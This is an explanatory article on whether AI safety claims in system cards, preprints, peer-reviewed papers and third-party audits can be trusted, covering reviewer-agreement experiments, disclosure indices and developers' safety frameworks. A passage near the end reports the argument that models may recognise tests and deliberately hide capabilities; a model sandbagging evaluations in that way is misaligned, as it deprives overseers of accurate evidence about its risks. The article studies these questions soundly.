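# Preprints, outside assessors and confidential access as grounds for trusting AI safety claims

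## What an AI safety claim is and who can check it

An AI safety claim is a published statement that an AI system falls below some threshold of danger, has adequate safeguards or is fit for release. Most come from the companies that build the systems. A company usually publishes a report with each new model, called a system card or model card, that describes the company's tests, the risks it looked for and the safeguards it added. Regulators, business customers, insurers and investors use these reports to decide how far to rely on a model, but very few of them could repeat the tests.

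A system card often looks like a scientific paper. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) noted in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, that developers present their results in the style of preprints but often omit basic details of method. A preprint is a paper made public before, or without, review by independent experts. In peer review, a journal or conference picks such experts to examine a paper before accepting it. These reviewers judge the manuscript but seldom rerun the experiments, and they usually could not rerun a test on an unreleased model.

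The other way to check a claim is third-party assessment, meaning any examination of a model or company by an organisation that is neither the developer nor its customer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides assessment into evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or company, and verification, which confirms whether a particular statement is true. An audit is a narrower kind of assessment in which the auditor uses non-public information to check stated claims or conduct against a standard, though many writers call any outside test an audit. Accreditation is an authority's formal recognition that an assessor is competent, independent and able to keep secrets. Financial auditors have long worked under accreditation schemes, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still calling for the AI field to set one up.

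### Scores and judgements

A safety claim can be descriptive, such as "The model refused 94% of harmful prompts", or normative, such as "The model is safe enough to release". *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) counts a claim as normative if the paper making it uses it in the abstract, conclusion or policy discussion to argue that a model should be released, that it falls above or below a danger threshold, or that its safeguards are adequate.

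A risk rating can depend on more than a test score. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that anyone may download. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge about human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the best result of the 13 models compared and about double the score needed to beat a median expert biologist. Reflection nonetheless rated the model's biological-weapons risk as "Limited", largely because other downloadable models already offer much the same capability. Both the score and the rating may be right. An outsider with the questions can check the score by rerunning the test, but the rating also depends on the premise that a developer is responsible only for the danger it adds to what is already available, which no test can establish.

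Developers know about this gap. In November 2026, Anthropic told its peers that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model did better on a set of tests someone built (Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*).

### Levels of access

What an outsider can check depends on what the developer lets them see.

- **Black-box access:** the assessor sends inputs and reads outputs, and so learns what the model does when asked.
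- **Gray-box access:** the assessor also sees some intermediate material, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, and gets hints of how an answer came about.
- **White-box access:** the assessor can inspect and alter the model's weights, the numbers that training has set, and so can attack it harder or retrain it to find out what it could do without its refusals.
- **Outside-the-box access:** the assessor reads code, training data, documents and internal test results, and learns what the company knew when it made its claim.
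- **Embedded access:** the assessor works inside the company much as an employee would, and can see whether the safeguards on paper operate in practice.

These kinds of access do not form a strict ranking, since an assessor may have a company's documents without its weights, or the reverse. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that it is too little for a rigorous audit, and that interpreting any audit's result requires knowing what access the auditor had. In practice, access is usually near the low end of the range. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that outside testers have typically reached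 models through an API, the interface that customers' software uses, and that the first embedded assessment of a developer's internal systems took place only in March 2026.

### A worked example: "no significant help towards biological weapons"

Suppose a system card includes the claim "an outside team found no significant help towards biological weapons". Vishwarupe and colleagues discuss almost the same sentence and write that a reader needs three things to evaluate it: the protocol, the threshold for "significant" and the reason for it, and the scope of the test set. Developers almost never publish the protocol or the reason for the threshold.

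*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually well-documented trial that shows why these details matter. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory on tasks that stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading models of the day, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

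The trial found no significant difference between the two groups' success rates, but the models may still have had an effect. So few people finished that the 95% confidence interval on the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplied it by about two and a half. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The trial ended in August 2025, so it did not directly measure any later model.

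A change of protocol can reverse a study's main finding. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a preprint from the same month, tested novices on biology problems at a computer rather than in a lab. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a statistically robust gain. A developer could cite either study accurately, but readers would get opposite impressions depending on which one it chose.

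Reflection's report on Beam contains a smaller trial. Twenty people without science backgrounds had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus, ten of them with Beam and ten with a rival model, Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps novices, but conceded that the result is not statistically significant. No group worked without a model, so the trial can compare Beam with Kimi but cannot measure what either adds to an ordinary internet search. The many zeros are some evidence that novices make little progress on this task in five hours with a chatbot.

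Most of what a reader needs to judge such trials can be published without causing harm. The table draws on McCaslin and colleagues' checklist and the items Vishwarupe and colleagues ask for.

| What the reader needs | What it settles | Safe to publish? |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol: participants, time allowed, comparison group | What "help" means, and compared with what | Mostly |
| Threshold for "significant", its reason, and whether the team fixed it beforehand | Whether any result could have counted as bad news | Yes |
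| Exact model version, and which safeguards were on | Whether the team tested the model that the public gets | Yes |
| Qualifications of testers and graders, and who paid them | Competence and conflicts of interest | Yes, without names if need be |
| Results with margins of error | Whether the team found no effect or had too few people to tell | Yes |
| Tasks, model answers and grading rubric | Whether the test was hard enough and close to the real threat | Often only a redacted sample |
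| Pathogens and laboratory steps in detail | Whether the scenario is realistic | No |

For the hazardous rows, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. Secrecy can also affect the measurement. The experts who wrote the rubric for Reflection's trial left out several key indicators to avoid giving attackers a guide, so the graders scored each plan against an incomplete list. The need to keep such details secret does not explain why a report would omit a threshold.

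### Four questions about the checker

Even when a protocol is complete, the reader still has to rely on whoever ran the test. Four questions about that person or organization need separate answers, because a good answer to one does not imply a good answer to the others.

An assessor described as external may not be independent of the developer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research on early audits in which the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work, set its scope and in some cases could veto publication of bad results.

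Readers often cannot tell whether a checker is competent. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 reports, some by developers and some by outside bodies, that evaluated leading models. Twelve gave some account of the evaluators' expertise, and three described the evaluators' background.

*Is the checker well informed?* METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. METR disclosed in the review that it had read five passages missing from the public version, so someone who reads only that version has less information for judging the report.

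A checker may be free to publish its verdict but not the evidence behind it. In May 2026 METR (2026) published its view that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, so METR was free to criticize the company publicly. Four METR researchers later spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how far AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR takes no money from AI companies, though one co-author received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. The researchers were therefore well informed and largely independent, but outsiders could not assess the most important data they had seen.

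An assessor may review private evidence and publish a conclusion about it. Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of the safety group Redwood Research, calls this "evidence-laundering", though he does not mean it as an insult. He also distinguishes assessors who generate facts, for instance by attacking a safeguard, from those who analyse evidence that others gathered. The two jobs require different skills, so competence at one is weak evidence of competence at the other.

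Put to the four usual sources of reassurance, the questions get these typical answers.

| | Independent? | Competent? | Well informed? | Free to publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's preprint or system card | No | Usually, about the model; less surely about weapons | Yes, more than anyone | Yes, and free to leave things out |
| Peer-reviewed paper | Reviewers usually are; authors may not be | On method; not always on the threat | Reviewers know what the manuscript tells them | The paper is public; the reviews often are not |
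| Outside test | Depends on who chose and paid the tester | Varies, and reports seldom show it | Often limited to inputs and outputs | Depends on the contract |
| Secret government test | Of the company, yes; of the state's own interests, no | Can draw on classified expertise | Potentially very well, on model and threat alike | Hardly at all |

A preprint by a team with no tie to a developer, such as the trial by Hong and colleagues, rates much higher on independence than the first row, which is a reason not to treat "preprint" as a grade of quality. The last row shows the sharpest trade-off, because a test that stays secret can lead to a safer model but gives the public nothing to check. Brundage and colleagues report that testers at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

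### The dispute over what should count

Vishwarupe and colleagues are among those who think that unreviewed papers cannot support safety judgements. They want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to sort safety claims by how much of the evidence others can examine. Authors who publish everything needed for a rerun could claim full support. Authors with hazardous material would show it to a confidential panel and claim qualified support. Authors who could show their evidence to nobody could mention the result as context, but could not use it to claim that a model is below a danger threshold. They answer the objection that companies can simply publish on their own websites by arguing that companies submit their best work to conferences because peer review gives it a legitimacy that corporate publication lacks. That is true of research papers but much less true of system cards, which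 companies issue on launch day without submitting them to a conference. The proposed panel would also begin with at most five papers a cycle.

Others rely on open criticism. A new model may be out of date before a journal has found reviewers, whereas a critic can publish a response online within days, and anyone can reply to it. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually do not explain in their reports why their results, which often look strong, indicate safety. Readers can notice that gap without confidential data. But the post also argues that companies share too little for outsiders to tell how badly the tests underestimate the models, and more criticism of the same reports will not provide the missing information.

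Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot produce well-founded trust, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They therefore call for auditors with deep, secure access. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) goes further and would require security clearance for gray-box and white-box audits of highly capable models, since a list of a model's flaws can also help people misuse it. Everyone without clearance must then take the auditor's word, and the auditor may depend on the company for continued access.

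The three camps agree more than they seem to. With the confidential panel, the independent body's statement and the deep-access audit, a few vetted people see the dangerous material and the public gets an account of their conclusions. The sharpest remaining disagreement is over evidence that a developer won't show to any outsider. Vishwarupe and colleagues would give no weight in a release decision to a claim that rests on such evidence, whereas under present practice a company can make the claim and still release the model.

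## Studies of preprints and peer review

A lack of peer review is a reason to distrust a safety claim only if reviewers can tell sound papers from unsound ones. Researchers have tested whether they can by giving the same papers to two sets of reviewers and by comparing preprints with the versions journals later published. None of these studies focused on AI safety papers, so applying their findings to safety claims means extrapolating from medicine and from machine learning in general.

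### Two committees, the same papers

Cortes and Lawrence ran an experiment on NeurIPS peer review while chairing the conference's programme in 2014 (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). They drew about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random, split the reviewers into two committees and had each committee judge the drawn papers independently, with at least three reviewers to a paper. By 2021 submissions had grown more than fivefold, and researchers often complained that reviewing had become noisier, so that year's chairs repeated the experiment. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues copied a tenth of the papers, gave each copy its own reviewers and told none of the reviewers that a second copy existed (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023).

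| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees split | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Expected splits if both had drawn lots | 38% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 18% | 15% |

So about half of the papers at the conference were accepted because of which reviewers they happened to get. If both committees had chosen papers at random at the 2021 acceptance rate, each would have rejected about 77% of the other's choices, so the real committees' rate of disagreement was about a third lower than chance. They agreed mostly on which papers to leave out. In 2021 both committees accepted 99 papers and neither accepted 580, including 118 that the authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. The committees hardly agreed on which papers were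 the best. If the conference had accepted only the papers that a committee singled out for a talk or a special mention, each committee would have rejected 89% of the other's picks.

Cortes and Lawrence traced the disagreement to the scores. They modelled each score as a sum:

score = quality that all reviewers see + this reviewer's general leniency + this reviewer's own opinion of this paper

In the model fitted to about 6,000 scores from 2014, the part of a score that reviewers shared had a variance of 1.28, and the part that reflected a reviewer's private opinion had a variance of 1.27. So after the chairs had corrected for leniency, about half of the variation in scores came from views that the other reviewers did not share. The model predicts a correlation of 0.50 between the two committees' scores, and the correlation in the experiment was 0.55.

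The shared half need not be correct either. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that ranked papers by the number of references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. They had no record of which papers were right, so they looked at citations seven years later, which measure influence and can be high even for a wrong paper. Scores had no significant correlation with citations among 414 accepted papers, but higher scores went with more citations among 680 rejected papers that they traced to other outlets. They concluded that the 2014 process was good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones.

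The headline figure of one half is probably too pessimistic for safety claims, because reviewers also score novelty and interest, which reasonable people judge differently. When the 2021 chairs asked the senior reviewers of split papers why the decisions differed, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline and the committees did not really disagree. But in some cases one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method. Four papers that one committee had accepted were left out of the conference because the chairs considered a flaw in each to be fatal. The committees could not agree on whether the flaw was fatal in two more papers.

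The experiment's results on ethics flags are the closest to AI safety and the least encouraging. Reviewers could flag a paper for a separate ethics review. One set of committees flagged 23 of the 882 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

### From preprint to journal

If review corrected many errors, a preprint's conclusions would often change before a journal published it. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) looked for such changes in 184 biology and medical preprints that journals had published by the end of April 2020. Four annotators compared the abstracts and graded each difference. A main conclusion changed distinctly in 17.2% of the COVID-19 papers and 7.2% of the others. Over half of the abstracts had smaller changes that slightly altered, strengthened or softened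 a conclusion. One of the 184 papers contradicted its preprint.

*Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* covers 152 preprints of clinical trials that researchers posted in 2021. Of these, 119 later appeared in a journal. In 65 of the journal versions (55%), the outcomes, analyses, results or conclusions differed from those in the preprint, but the main conclusion changed in only two.

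These numbers count against the idea that unreviewed papers are mostly wrong, but they don't show that preprints in general are reliable. Both comparisons leave out preprints that no journal had published, which is where the worst papers would be. Brierley and colleagues' comparison left out nearly all preprints, since journals had published only 4% of the COVID-19 preprints and 3% of the rest by the cut-off date. The comparisons also can't isolate the effect of reviewers, because some authors post a preprint after a first round of review, and others revise because a colleague spotted something. A conclusion that survives review unchanged may have been right from the start, or the reviewers may have missed an error in it.

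System cards escape this kind of study altogether, because they have no journal version to compare them with.

### What a reviewer of a safety paper can see

A reviewer normally receives the manuscript, its appendices and whatever code or data the authors choose to attach, and readers get the same material once the paper is out. In much of machine learning this is enough, because anyone who doubts a result can rerun it. In a safety paper, the authors often hold back the decisive evidence, such as the hazardous test questions, the full set of model answers or the version of the model without safeguards. Conference reviewers cannot compel authors to share this evidence and usually have no secure way to receive it. Vishwarupe and colleagues' confidential panel would fill this gap.

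Suppose a developer runs a biological-risk test five times and writes up only the mildest result. The manuscript would look the same as an honest account of a single run. A careful reviewer would ask how many times the test was run, but would have to trust the developer's answer.

The 2021 experiment shows the same problem in a harmless form. NeurIPS has a checklist that asks authors whether they have included the code and data needed to reproduce their main results. Beygelzimer and colleagues completed it for their own report and answered no, because the reviews and submissions contain personal information that only the chairs and the platform's staff may see. That is a good reason, and the conference did publish both sets of reviews for the accepted papers, but an outside referee still could not have recomputed the 23%.

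Reviewers may also not check all the material they are given. On the conference's 2021 review form, reviewers who chose "fairly confident" were also stating that they had not carefully checked the mathematics and other details. The conference did not pay its roughly 8,000 reviewers.

### How much a passed review is worth

A reader can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to calculate how much a paper's acceptance should change their confidence in it. The numbers in this example are illustrative because nobody has measured them for safety papers.

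Suppose that 60% of the papers on a topic are sound, and that reviewers pass 40% of the sound papers and 15% of the unsound ones. Out of 1,000 papers, 600 are sound and 240 of those pass. The other 400 are unsound and 60 of those pass. A paper that has passed is therefore sound with probability 240/300, or 80%. The same calculation in odds is

odds after passing = odds before × (pass rate of sound papers ÷ pass rate of unsound papers)

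which gives 1.5 × (40 ÷ 15) = 4, or four to one. Review contributes only the ratio in brackets. If the pass rate of unsound papers rises towards that of sound ones, the gain shrinks and then disappears.

| Sound papers that pass | Unsound papers that pass | Chance that a passed paper is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 15% | 80% |
| 40% | 20% | 75% |
| 40% | 30% | 67% |
| 40% | 40% | 60% |

In the bottom row, the conference still rejects 60% of submissions, so it looks selective, but acceptance is no evidence that a paper is sound. Withholding data brings a safety paper closer to this case, because if the flaw is in evidence the reviewers never see, they will accept the flawed paper about as often as a sound one.

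In the same example, the absence of review gives little reason to doubt a paper. An unreviewed paper has a 60% chance of being sound, the rate for the topic as a whole, and even a paper that reviewers rejected has a 51% chance (360/700). A reader who trusts a company report less because it is a company report needs a reason other than the lack of review, such as the company's profit from a reassuring answer.

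If two committees make independent errors, 96 sound papers and 9 unsound ones pass both reviews, which raises the probability that a passing paper is sound to 91%. But the errors are unlikely to be independent if both committees read the same manuscript with the same omissions, because they will tend to make the same mistake.

### Machine-written papers and reviews

Since 2025, language models have changed both what reviewers receive and how they review it. The strain is clearest at arXiv, which carries most AI preprints and relies on volunteer moderators to screen submissions, but does not peer-review them. In October 2025 its computer-science section announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that it would accept review articles (surveys of other people's work) and position papers (arguments for a view) only after they had passed peer review at a journal or conference. 404 Media quoted arXiv's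 explanation that language models had made such papers "fast and easy to write", and that moderators were enforcing an old rule more strictly. The Decoder noted that the rule does not affect ordinary research papers. On its face, a company can therefore post a report of its own safety tests without peer review, while a critic who surveys such reports and argues that they are inadequate may have to pass peer review first.

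In May 2026 arXiv went further and set a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain clear proof that they did not check a model's output, such as references to papers that do not exist. According to 404 Media, after the ban their papers must pass peer review before arXiv will accept them. Times Higher Education reported in *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) that research-integrity specialists welcomed the penalty but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale. From 1 October arXiv also limited each submitter to two papers a month. According to The Insider, it had received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier, and its artificial-intelligence section had grown more than sixfold. Avasthi (2026) objects that volunteers' available time now determines how much science enters the record.

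When a larger share of submissions is weak, acceptance is weaker evidence that a paper is sound, even if reviewers work as well as before. If the share of sound papers in the example falls from 60% to 30%, the probability that an accepted paper is sound falls from 80% to 53%.

Reviewers use the same tools. ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, makes its submissions and reviews public, and Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran them through a detector. It classed 15,899 of the reviews for the 2026 conference, or 21%, as entirely machine-written, and detected some AI involvement in more than half. Pangram sells the detector, so it benefits from a striking result, but when the firm tested it on human-written reviews from 2022, it classed none as entirely machine-written.

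Reviews with more machine-written text gave higher scores. Emi takes this as a sign that reviewers are letting AI judge the papers as well as write the reviews, but lenient or hurried reviewers may be more likely to use AI. If machine-written reviews give every paper a higher score, they make peer review a weaker filter. Adding ten percentage points to both pass rates in the example lowers the 80% to 75%. ICLR responded that it would use detectors to flag suspect papers and reviews, and have human chairs look for concrete faults such as false claims.

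*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an experiment at ICML 2026 in which the organisers randomly assigned reviewers either to a ban on language models or to a policy that allowed limited help. The choice of policy had almost no effect on scores, reviewers' confidence or which papers were accepted, though reviews were 5.5–7% longer under the permissive policy. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted to using a model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted to at least one use that it forbade. Because so many reviewers broke the rules, the experiment measures the effect of announcing a policy and can't show that machine-written reviews are as good as human ones.

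Some conferences have begun to reject machine-written papers. The organisers of the position-paper track at NeurIPS (2026) decided to reject 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, for breaking a rule that authors must substantially write their own text. They asked for evidence of compliance on another 123. They complained more about the work left to reviewers when authors submit unchecked machine text than about whether the text was true.

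Invented citations are a simple test of how closely reviewers look, because anyone can check whether a reference exists. GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, examined 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025 and found at least 100 references to works that do not exist. Its report lists 53 affected papers, while The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* gives 51. At least three people had reviewed each paper. The NeurIPS board said in a statement to Goldman (2026: *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*) that a bad reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper, and that an author may only have asked a model to format a citation.

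The board is right about that, and 53 papers are only 1.1% of those checked. The rate is still higher than in other fields, though the comparison is rough because the teams used different methods. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* reports studies by a Columbia University team that found invented references in one of every 277 medical and life-science papers in the first weeks of 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. The team also found them in one of every 435 papers in science, engineering and computing. The NeurIPS cases show that a paper can pass three reviewers with an error that a web search would have exposed. Reviewers are unlikely to do better with errors they cannot look up.

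### The case against preprints, and the replies

One objection to relying on preprints is that they cite each other. Suppose a preprint reports that a safeguard blocks 95% of attacks. Two more preprints build on that result, and a fourth cites all three as agreeing that the safeguard works. The fourth paper's readers see three sources, but only one team measured the safeguard, and any mistake that team made carries over into the later papers. Such chains can grow quickly in AI. The technical report on Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a preprint with more than 11,000 citations on Google Scholar.

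But popular results also attract people who try to reproduce them. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, along with the model's weights and a preprint on how it was trained, other groups began reproducing the work within days. By the time *Nature* published a reviewed version in September, other researchers had tested the main ideas. Replication is a stronger check than review because a replicator repeats the experiment, while a referee only reads about it. It works when the code or weights are open and the test is safe to share. A claim about an unreleased model's ability to help with weapons meets neither condition, so papers can cite the claim, and then cite one another, without anyone replicating it.

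Peer review would not reliably remove this circularity either. Reviewed papers also cite preprints, and two accounts of how well review works, one by Cortes and Lawrence and one by Beygelzimer and colleagues, circulated as preprints and were written by people who had run the conference they studied.

Another objection is that companies never submit many of their most influential papers for review. Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, made this complaint in 2024 after OpenAI published a study which concluded, roughly, that its models did little to raise the risk of biological weapons. Marcus called the paper misleading and wrote that "Company white papers are not peer-reviewed articles", according to Axios' *Everybody wants to audit AI, but nobody knows how*. He also wrote that the results became more worrying on a closer look. This is the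 more serious charge, because an unreviewed paper can still be right, but a reassuring summary of worrying data misleads readers even if referees have approved it.

Marcus could make that charge soon after the study appeared because OpenAI had published enough to argue over. Formal review would have taken longer. NeurIPS took four months in 2021, from the May deadline to the September decisions, and the non-COVID papers in Brierley and colleagues' sample took a median of 101 days to go from preprint to journal. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, an online essay sceptical of many claims about AI risk, defends peer review only as a way to remove the most blatantly bad papers. Its author, who has reviewed for computer-science conferences, thinks the real test of a study is the criticism it receives after publication.

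Authors can ignore public criticism, but not formal review. An editor can hold a paper back until the authors answer a referee's question. A critic with a blog cannot, and a company that has already released its model has little reason to revisit the matter.

The last reply is that setting a high standard of evidence before anyone may act can delay action on real risks, as Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. Readers argued over the same point in response to *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, whose author wanted high-quality studies, corroborated by other studies, before governments take drastic steps over AI. One commenter answered that keeping the status quo is also a decision, made under the same uncertainty. The author replied that the status quo is often the best choice, because money spent on AI risk could go to causes with better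 evidence behind them.

That reply works better for a charity dividing a budget than for a regulator, which must either allow a model's release or stop it. The developer's assurances are usually as unreviewed as the critics' warnings, so a rule that ignored all unreviewed evidence would exclude both, and the outcome would depend on the default. A high standard of evidence favours release if developers may release a model until somebody proves it dangerous, but favours delay if they must first prove it safe. The commenter suggested requiring third-party audits of companies that train models above a certain size, so that regulators would have better evidence for their next decision.

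## Studies of what developers disclose

System cards are seldom peer reviewed, but anyone can compare them with a list of the information readers would need to verify their claims. Several teams have done this. Their studies measure what companies publish, so a bad result may mean that a company did poor work or that it did good work and didn't disclose it.

### The Transparency Index

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their leading models as of May 2025. The questions cover topics such as training data, water use and tests for dangerous behaviour. Two team members answered each question separately, agreed 89.4% of the time and settled disagreements by discussion. Each company could then respond to its draft scores by objecting or disclosing more. This process raised the average score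 by almost ten points.

The final average was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Most of the fall since 2024 comes from a change in the companies on the list. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse, but the eight whose changes the paper reports fell by only about six points on average. The four newcomers averaged 21.5. The team also changed the questions, adding 55 new ones, deliberately making several stricter and leaving only nine of the 100 the same.

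Individual lapses are better evidence of a decline than the average. OpenAI named the provider of its computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

Only ten of the questions fall under the headings of risks and model safeguards. The answers to a few of them, set beside those on capabilities, show how little a reader could check:

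| Kind of test | Companies that published results (of 13) | Companies that published the code and prompts to rerun it |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | 12 | 2 |
| What risks it poses | 4 | 1 (IBM) |
| Whether its safeguards work | 3 | 0 |

No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data.

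A low total does not show that a model is dangerous or that its developer tested it badly. The Index gives a question about water use the same weight as one about risk tests, so IBM's 95 does not mean that its models are the safest. The total also depends on a company's willingness to report on itself. The seven companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high on average as the six whose reports the team had to compile. A test counts as reproducible only if its code and prompts are public, so a developer loses the point even when it has good reason to withhold hazardous prompts.

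### What the safety frameworks promise

Many system cards say that a model is below a danger threshold, which usually comes from the company's safety framework, its policy for identifying and handling catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks that companies published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. The team, from the risk-management group SaferAI, based its 65 weighted criteria on practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One researcher scored the criteria on finding, analysing and treating risks, another those on governance, and two more reviewed all the marks. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving lower marks for phrases like "we may consider" than for firm commitments.

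Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Nuclear power has had decades to develop its practices, so some of the shortfall may only reflect how young the AI field is. But most companies could score much higher by copying their rivals, since matching the best provision any company had already adopted on each criterion would earn 54%.

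All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. If a company hasn't fixed a threshold, a claim in its system card that a model stays below it is hard to disprove. xAI's draft framework, for example, set specific capability thresholds, but the company removed them from the final version of August 2025. By then it had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability.

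Stelling and colleagues took each document at face value. They may therefore have underrated companies that do more than they write down and overrated those that break their promises, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without a model card. They also gave credit for having a threshold even if it was far too high to catch anything. Rankings also depend on the choice of criteria. Meta finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind in this study, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard with broader criteria, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The score for Anthropic applies to a May 2025 policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

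Newer evidence suggests the promises are weakening. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, gave no company more than a C+ in its AI Safety Index of July 2026. The index's evaluators concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). Stelling and colleagues had also found commitments that became vaguer between versions, often without explanation.

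### From a result to a conclusion

A company can publish its results and thresholds without the reasoning that connects them. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a June 2025 analysis by Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, found that this reasoning was usually missing from three leading developers' reports, especially for biological weapons and hacking.

Suppose a model outscores most experts on a virology quiz, and the report still concludes that the model is safe. The conclusion could be right if, for example, would-be attackers fail at laboratory work that the quiz does not cover. But nobody can dispute that reasoning unless the report includes it.

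Stein-Perlman's verdict is one reader's judgement. Anyone can check it against the published reports, although the public can't check many of the results he discusses. The verdict doesn't show that the models were dangerous, since a company may have a good safety argument that it never wrote down.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* reviews disclosures by leading developers and finds that they rarely test a model both before and after adding safeguards. Without both tests, readers sometimes can't tell what a result measured. With safeguards in place, a low score on a test of weapons knowledge could mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that it refused to share it. Someone who breaks the safeguards gets useful information only in the second case.

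In a post, Redwood Research makes a similar criticism of alignment assessments, which test whether a model would misbehave of its own accord. It argues that system cards and risk reports overstate the reliability of these assessments, because models can probably tell when they are being tested and might deliberately hide what they can do. Fuller disclosure would not solve this problem, since a test that the model recognised is a bad test however completely it is reported.

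Disclosure can fix many other problems, and McCaslin and colleagues wrote their reporting standard, STREAM, for that purpose. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and set 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. Some of the criteria call for the reasoning that Stein-Perlman found missing. Under STREAM, a report should state its danger threshold and what finding would overturn its conclusion. It should also give the number of test runs, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement among them.

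McCaslin and colleagues use OpenAI's report on the model o3 to show why small details matter. For that report, OpenAI took ProtocolQA, a published multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, and made the questions open-ended. This made the test harder and more realistic, but it also meant that o3's score was not directly comparable with older scores.

STREAM scores how well a report describes a test, not how good the test is, so a thorough description of a useless test could get a full score. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies STREAM to three reports from spring 2025. The developers wrote those reports before the standard existed, so the gaps show what information readers lacked, not that anyone broke a rule.

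### The Oxford proposal

In May 2026 Vishwarupe and colleagues, all at Oxford, drew a general conclusion from this kind of evidence. In most of machine learning, they argue, researchers expect more openness for more important claims, but in AI safety the most consequential claims are the hardest to reproduce. They call this an "evidential inversion" and set it out by type of claim:

| Type of claim | Consequence | What outsiders can reproduce |
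|---|---|---|
| Ordinary research result, such as image recognition | Low to moderate | Most of it: code, weights and a fixed test set are public |
| Capability score, such as a general-knowledge exam | Moderate | Some of it: the questions are often public |
| Safety score, such as the share of harmful prompts refused | High | Little: the developer gives a summary figure |
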